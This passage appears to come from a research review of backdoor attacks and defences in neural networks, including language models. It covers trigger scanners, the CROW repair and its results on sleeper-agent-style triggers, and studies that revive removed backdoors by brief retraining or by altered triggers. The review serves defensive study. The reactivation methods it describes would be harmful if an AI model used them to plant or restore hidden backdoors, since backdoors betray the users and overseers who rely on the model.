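The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models backdoored to repeat a fixed sentence and in five of six backdoored to write vulnerable code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. In three of the five fixed-sentence models where it failed, a piece of the attacker's output ranked above the trigger. The scanner does not need to find the exact trigger, because fragments of it often activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. *Defense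 Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could activate a backdoor.

The next table gives detection rates for models with a fixed output. ICLScan tests how readily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt, and its user must know the bad behaviour in advance.

| Model | Number | BAIT | ICLScan | Memorisation scanner |
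|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT's percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of models out of six or 12, so its test set may have differed slightly. It still did clearly worse than in its developers' own tests.

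The scanner needs no clean training data, only the model's files and a few dozen ordinary prompts. However, a defender needs some idea of what bad output might look like, because the scanner's last step looked for repetitive answers in one experiment and used a code checker in the other. The weights of the three signs also differed between the experiments.

The training data also made memorisation easy, since half of the roughly 2,600 examples in the fixed-sentence experiment contained the same trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responds to an obsession with a fictional franchise, and found only one related text among 512 samples. This was not a full run of the scanner, as it used short samples and one setting, but it suggests that triggers based on meaning leave fewer traces. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* searched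 for such triggers using the model's internal activity, and succeeded with toy backdoors but not with more realistic ones.

### Repair by smoothing changes between layers

Neither scanner repairs the model. Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, offer a repair that requires neither the trigger nor a trusted model. They noticed that triggers cause abrupt changes in a token's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents it at each layer. If $H_t^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $t$ at layer $l$, their measure of these changes over $T$ tokens and $N$ layers is

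$$L_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{l=2}^{N}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-\cos\big(H_t^{(l)},H_t^{(l-1)}\big)\Big).$$

It is zero when every hidden state points in the same direction as the one before. For each batch of clean text, CROW does the following:

1. Compute $L_{\text{cons}}$, and shift every input number by a small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases it. This stands in for the unknown trigger.
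2. Run the shifted input through the model and compute the measure again, giving $L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce $L_{\text{LM}} + \alpha L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$, where $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual error in predicting the original text.

The aim is to stop small changes from growing as they pass through the layers, which is also why CLP prunes sensitive channels. Without the artificial shift, one backdoor that makes the model refuse requests kept an ASR of 49%, compared with 20% for the full method.

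CROW used 100 clean instructions with their answers and took less than four minutes per model. The table shows averages over five attacks. Another language model scored helpfulness out of ten.

| Model and backdoor | ASR, none | ASR, fine-tuning | ASR, CROW | Helpfulness, none | Helpfulness, fine-tuning | Helpfulness, CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, hostile answers | 33% | 10% | 1% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 3.8 |
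| Llama 2 7B, refusal | 84% | 66% | 5% | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Llama 2 13B, hostile answers | 57% | 30% | 2% | 2.7 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| Llama 2 13B, refusal | 90% | 63% | 7% | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B, hostile answers | 53% | 43% | 2% | 3.4 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | 85% | 78% | 2% | 5.2 | 5.1 | 4.5 |

CROW removed the backdoors far more reliably than fine-tuning on the same 100 examples, but the resulting models were less helpful in all six rows. Four of the 30 ASRs were above 5%, the worst at 25%, although Min and colleagues say that CROW consistently brings the ASR below 5%. CROW also worked on two backdoors that respond to meaning, lowering the ASR from 38% to 0.6% for one and from 89% to 3.5% for the other.

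One of the five attacks used the sleeper agents' trigger phrase, "Current year: 2024", and CROW reduced its attack success rate to below 1% in every case. These models gave hostile answers or refused requests instead of writing vulnerable code, so the test does not repeat the 2024 study. Ordinary fine-tuning also removed some of these backdoors, so they were probably easier to remove than the sleeper agents' backdoors.

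A defender who doesn't know the attack would have trouble choosing $\alpha$. Min and colleagues used 5.5 for hostile answers and 11 for refusals. For the refusal backdoor that kept an ASR of 20%, raising $\alpha$ by 1 brought the ASR below 3%, but they could measure this only because they had the trigger. Their 100 clean examples also came from the dataset they had poisoned to create the backdoors, and a defender's own text might match the model's training data less closely. They did not test the method against an attacker who trains the backdoor to keep changes between layers small.

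## Whether a repaired model is free of its backdoor

A low attack success rate (ASR) after a repair shows only that one trigger no longer works on one set of weights. In 2024, two groups revived backdoors in repaired image classifiers that had a low ASR, one by briefly retraining the models and the other by altering the trigger. Clean accuracy can also mislead, because a repair may greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes while leaving the average unchanged. A defender without labels can measure neither ASR nor clean accuracy, and so has to choose the strength of a repair without them.

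A low attack success rate (ASR) is weak evidence that a backdoor is gone, because ASR counts only the model's final answers, not how close each one was. Suppose the correct class's logit normally exceeds the target's by 6, and the trigger adds 10 to the target's logit, so the target wins by 4. If a repair halves the trigger's effect to 5, the correct class wins by 1. The ASR could fall almost to zero while half of the backdoor's effect remains, and a small further increase in the target's logit would bring the attacker's answer back.

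### Retraining a repaired model

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, supplied that push by retraining. They repaired backdoored models with five methods that use labelled data: Adversarial Neuron Pruning, I-BAU, FT-SAM, FST and BTI-DBF. FT-SAM fine-tunes the model towards weights that tolerate small changes. FST resets the final layer and moves its weights away from their old values. BTI-DBF reconstructs the trigger and trains the model to ignore it.

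They then trained each repaired CIFAR-10 model for five passes on 1,000 images, of which one to ten, depending on the attack, carried the trigger and the attacker's label. They kept this number low enough that a clean model would not learn the backdoor from these images alone. As a second control, they repaired some models using the attacker's real trigger with correct labels, which a defender could not normally do. The table shows ASRs in percent for a ResNet-18. SSBA is an attack whose faint trigger differs from image to image.

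| Model | After repair, average | BadNets, retrained | Blended noise, retrained | SSBA, retrained | Label-consistent, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Repaired with the real trigger | 1.3 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 1.5 | 100.0 | 54.9 | 82.7 | 97.9 |
| I-BAU | 2.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 99.3 |
| FT-SAM | 3.0 | 100.0 | 78.9 | 72.2 | 97.9 |
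| FST | 0.7 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 85.5 | 90.4 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 68.6 | 100.0 |
| PAM (described below) | 2.2 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 8.3 |

This is convincing evidence because five triggered images could not train the BadNets backdoor into the clean model, but the same five completely restored it in all five ordinary repairs. The ASR after repair also poorly predicted whether a backdoor would return. FST had the lowest ASR, level with the clean model's, but its backdoors came back almost in full.

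A few repairs resisted the return of particular backdoors on other networks or with less poisoning. For example, after I-BAU repaired a ResNet-50 backdoored with BadNets, the attack's success rate rose back to only 18%. But none of the five ordinary repairs consistently resisted the backdoor's return.

An attacker usually cannot retrain someone else's model, but the owner might reintroduce the backdoor by fine-tuning the repaired model on newly gathered images that include a few poisoned ones.

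### Why the backdoor returns so easily

Min and colleagues looked for an explanation by mixing the weights of each backdoored model, $W_0$, with those of its repaired version, $W_1$:

$$W_t = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1$$

For the ordinary repairs, the ASR rose above 20% once the backdoored model made up more than about half of the mixture. For models repaired with the real trigger, it stayed at 2% or less until the backdoored share passed about 80%. The ordinary repairs therefore seem to leave the model so close to the backdoored one that a little retraining can undo them.

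Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), tries to move the model further away. It trains on clean images and on images with a reconstructed trigger, all with correct labels. At each step it computes the correction at a point partway back towards the backdoored model, then applies that correction to the current weights $W$:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, \nabla \mathcal{L}\Big(W + \rho\, \frac{W_0 - W}{\|W_0 - W\|_2}\Big)$$

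Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\rho$ is how far back to look. The trigger works better at that point, so the correction is larger. The reconstructed triggers come from BTI-DBF, which failed on its own. Combining BTI-DBF with FT-SAM also failed, with ASRs of 92% to 100% after retraining, so looking back along this path seems to matter.

PAM's average ASR after retraining was 4.6% for the CIFAR-10 models in the table and 7.5% on TinyImageNet, although the paper's text gives a figure below 4.5% for all three datasets tested. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that PAM is limited by how well it reconstructs the trigger, and that it does this poorly for backdoors that overlap with ordinary features. They propose BI-BAU, which trains the model to resist perturbations that resemble the backdoor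 but leave an image's main content intact. They report a low ASR even after reactivation. BI-BAU also needs a small labelled set.

### Changing the trigger instead of the model

Min and colleagues also revived backdoors without changing the repaired model. They trained a small network to add faint noise to triggered images, so that the repaired model would respond as its retrained version did. This raised the ASR by 66 points on average. They describe the attack as needing only queries, but fitting the noise requires a retrained copy of the repaired model, which can't be made without the model's weights. Noise fitted to one repaired model had an average ASR of 32% against the others, which is probably a better estimate for an attacker without the weights.

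Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, first measured how much of a backdoor remains inside a repaired model. They picked out the channels that respond most to the trigger and compared their activity on triggered images with that of the same channels in the backdoored model. If $S^{(l)}$ is the similarity in layer $l$, from 0 to 1, their backdoor existence coefficient over $N$ layers is

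$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{S^{(l)}_{\text{repaired}} - S^{(l)}_{\text{clean}}}{1 - S^{(l)}_{\text{clean}}}.$$

The coefficient measures how much of the backdoor remains in a repaired model, from 0 for a clean model to 1 for the backdoored model. If a layer's similarity to the backdoored model is 0.40 in a clean model and 0.85 in the repaired model, that layer contributes (0.85 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.75. Many repaired models had a high coefficient despite an attack success rate (ASR) near zero. A defender cannot compute the coefficient, since it requires the trigger and a clean model.

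They then searched for a single perturbation, changing each pixel by at most 5% of its range, that would make the trigger work again on any image. One version of the search used the model's weights, and another used only its output scores, with up to 10,000 queries per image. The table shows average ASRs over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, in percent.

| Repair | After repair | Altered trigger, with weights | Altered trigger, queries only |
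|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.2 | 97.6 | 71.6 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 29.0 | 97.2 | 54.0 |
| I-BAU | 6.8 | 84.8 | 60.3 |
| FT-SAM | 4.4 | 96.0 | 75.1 |
| SAU | 2.1 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| FST | 2.4 | 96.5 | 55.3 |

SAU, which trains the model to resist small perturbations, held up best against queries. FST also did fairly well, perhaps because it resets the final layer, but its coefficient was high and its backdoors had returned easily under retraining. Resistance to one kind of reactivation therefore seems to be a poor predictor of resistance to another.

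An optimised perturbation can fool a clean network too, so these high ASRs do not prove that a backdoor remains. On CIFAR-10, the same attack reached 85% on clean models with access to the weights and 57% with queries, compared with averages of 94% and 60% on repaired models, so most of the effect there did not depend on a backdoor. The gap was wider on TinyImageNet, where the attack reached 40% on clean models and 71% on repaired ones with access to the weights, and 14% and 41% with queries. The averages for repaired models also include some where the repair had failed outright, such as four of the seven Neural Cleanse models. The retraining experiments are therefore better evidence that a backdoor survives repair.

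Zhu, Liang and Wu also fitted perturbations to some repaired models and tried them on others, and the ASRs were again high. The FT-SAM column of these results is doubtful, because its seven figures match the seven for I-BAU in the experiment with weights. Altered triggers also worked on CLIP, where they raised the average ASR after CleanCLIP from 27% to 80%, but the comparison with clean models covered only image classifiers.

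Adding random noise to every query offered limited protection. With the strongest noise, the altered trigger still worked 57% to 75% of the time, and clean accuracy fell to between 67% and 70%.

### Data-free repairs and edited adapters

The 2024 studies did not test the label-free repairs, but later work covers a data-free one. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) retrained repaired versions of LLaVA, a language model that also accepts images, on poisoned examples. As few as 50 examples restored a high ASR in models repaired with CLP or Fine-Pruning. The ASR rose much more slowly in models repaired with OrthoPurify, the paper's own method, which removes suspect directions from the weights. The comparison did not include a clean model, so it does not show how many fewer poisoned examples were needed because of the old backdoor.

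In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) included that control for backdoors in adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise a language model. Removing one direction from each part of an adapter lowered the ASR from 60.4% to zero. After a single pass over five poisoned examples, the ASR returned to between 92% and 100%, and several other weight edits did no better. The clean base model stayed at zero after one pass but also reached 100% after two, so only the first pass reveals a leftover backdoor.

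Their remedy replaces six directions with directions from a harmless adapter. In their larger test, the attack success rate was about 1% after one pass and 43% after two. A defender may not have a harmless adapter for the same task, and with a makeshift one built from 100 examples, the rate after two passes was 67%.

Distillation into a partly reset copy still needs a test of this kind. Resetting many weights moves the student away from the backdoored model, which should make the backdoor harder to revive if Min and colleagues are right about distance. However, FST also resets weights, and backdoors could still be revived in models it had repaired. MM-BM and NDSBM change no weights, so by the same reasoning the backdoors they suppress should be easy to revive.

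### How researchers usually test defences

Most papers leave out other tests besides reactivation. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"; Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences from leading conferences. About 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% used the full ImageNet. (The survey's conclusion gives 73% as the share that used *only* these two small datasets, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that most papers used three.) BadNets and blended patterns were the most common attacks, and ResNets the most common networks. Only 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows the defence, and about 5% reported the defence's running time.

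Abad and colleagues then tested a selection of defences themselves on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with four network designs and five attacks. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing. The researchers used each defence's default settings, which they admit probably understates what some defences can do, but a defender without labels often has no other settings available.

Results on small datasets did not carry over to ImageNet. Neural Attention Distillation was among the best defences on MNIST and CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet both it and I-BAU destroyed accuracy on clean inputs. Even on CIFAR-100, models with no backdoor averaged only 40% accuracy after I-BAU, compared with 68% after Neural Attention Distillation. Only Metasift worked well on ImageNet, but it screens data before training, so it cannot help someone who downloads a finished model.

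They also scored how much each defence's ASR varied between datasets. I-BAU was one of the most consistent, but a network that has stopped recognising anything can also have a consistently low ASR. Chance affected the results too, as the ASR fluctuated widely for more than half of the defences when they repeated one BadNets experiment ten times.

Their experiments did not include CLP, MM-BD or distillation into a partly reset copy. Most results for those methods on larger datasets come from the methods' developers and from papers that introduce new attacks.

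### What average accuracy hides

Even a repair that preserves clean accuracy may change what the model gets right. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, compare each class before and after repair. If $A_c$ is the clean accuracy on class $c$, the preservation loss is

$$D_c = \max\big(0,\; A_c^{\text{before}} - A_c^{\text{after}}\big).$$

A class that improves counts as zero, so its gain doesn't offset another class's loss. They report the largest loss and the average loss over the worst-affected fifth of classes. The next table gives some of their results, with changes in percentage points.

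| Dataset, attack and repair | ASR after repair | Change in clean accuracy | Loss in the worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets, Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 5.1% | −1.2 | 15.5 |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets, Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 5.7% | −1.9 | 52.0 |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets, fine-tuning | 1.8% | −0.6 | 13.7 |
| CIFAR-100, input-aware trigger, D3 | 0.1% | +0.7 | 25.0 |
| Traffic signs, input-aware trigger, I-BAU | 0.9% | +0.7 | 25.2 |

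The 52-point loss fell on the attacker's target class, which makes sense if pruning removed neurons that the backdoor shared with that class. But in 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair, the target class was never the worst affected. Different repairs also tended to harm different classes, so a user cannot easily predict which classes to check. D3, much like PAM, deliberately moves the model away from its backdoored weights, and its losses suggest that this harms performance.

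Some of these losses are probably noise. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class. If a repair randomly changed whether the model was right on 15 images in each class, a class's accuracy would typically move by about four points, and the worst of the 100 classes would lose about ten. The 13.7-point loss after fine-tuning is not far above ten points, but the losses of 25 and 52 points are.

The measure also misses changes within a class. Take a model tested on 100 cats and 100 dogs, and two possible repairs:

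| | Cats right | Dogs right | Accuracy | Largest class loss | Right before, wrong now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 90 | 70 | 80% | – | – |
| Repair A | 70 | 90 | 80% | 20 points | 20 images |
| Repair B | 90 | 70 | 80% | 0 points | 30 images |

Repair A gets 20 more cats wrong and 20 more dogs right. Repair B corrects the predictions for 10 cats and 20 dogs, but gets 10 other cats and 20 other dogs wrong. Repair B has no preservation loss, yet 60 of the 200 predictions have changed between right and wrong. Someone who had checked the old model on particular images could no longer rely on those checks.

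### Choosing settings without labels

Almost every repair has a setting that trades clean accuracy against ASR, and researchers usually choose it after measuring both. Song and colleagues saved several versions of each repaired model, discarded those with an ASR above 10%, and kept the most accurate of the rest. Min and colleagues tried a range of pruning thresholds for Adversarial Neuron Pruning and reported the best result. These are reasonable ways to study what a repair can achieve, but they overstate the results a defender without the trigger or labels should expect.

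The table compares how the developers of seven repairs chose their main settings.

| Repair | How the developers chose the setting |
|---|---|
| CLP | Fixed threshold for each dataset, the same for every attack |
| Distillation into a partly reset copy | Fixed reset shares and 100 passes |
| MM-BM | Tightened the limits while labelled accuracy stayed at 95% or more |
| NDSBM | Fixed 50 passes, with no stated rule for weighting narrow limits against unchanged potentials |
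| TBAR | Used accuracy and ASR on a validation set, or an accuracy floor when the trigger was unknown |
| CROW | One value for hostile answers and another for refusals |
| PAM | 0.5 or 0.9 on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack |

CLP and distillation thus come closest to the conditions a label-free defender faces. Among the detectors, MM-BD used one threshold for all its main datasets. A fixed setting can still fail on a new network, as CLP's did in the BadSNN tests.

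In PAM, the choice of step size can matter a lot. Against the blended-noise attack, a step size of 0.1 left an ASR of 33% after retraining, while 0.5 left 2.7% and lowered accuracy by less than a point. Min and colleagues suggest choosing the largest step that keeps clean accuracy above a floor such as 92%, which again requires labels. The repair by Min, Pham and Sun that resets suspicious neurons also requires labels, because its first stage stops only when measured accuracy has fallen to a set minimum.

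A defender with clean but unlabelled images can get part of the way by comparing predictions before and after repair. Any image that the old model got right and that keeps its answer is still right. If the two models disagree on a share $d$ of the images, then on those images

$$\text{accuracy after} \;\ge\; \text{accuracy before} - d.$$

If disagreement is 3%, accuracy has fallen by at most three points. In the cat and dog example, Repair B would show at least 30% disagreement, so this check would catch the changes that both accuracy and the class-by-class measure miss. The check can be too strict, because it also counts corrected mistakes as disagreement.

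The defender can use agreement with the original model to decide when a repair has changed the model too much, but not whether it has removed the backdoor, because an unrepaired model agrees with the original perfectly and still has its backdoor.

Defenders could choose a repair setting by planting their own backdoor in a copy of the model, using the model's predictions as labels for the clean images. They would then look for a setting that stops the planted trigger from working, even after brief retraining. This needs no labelled data and lets them measure an actual attack success rate (ASR). But the setting would suit the attacker's backdoor only if the two backdoors were similar, and PAM's developers used different step sizes even among four standard attacks. The test could be misleading if the attacker spreads the backdoor over many ordinary channels, as Grond does.
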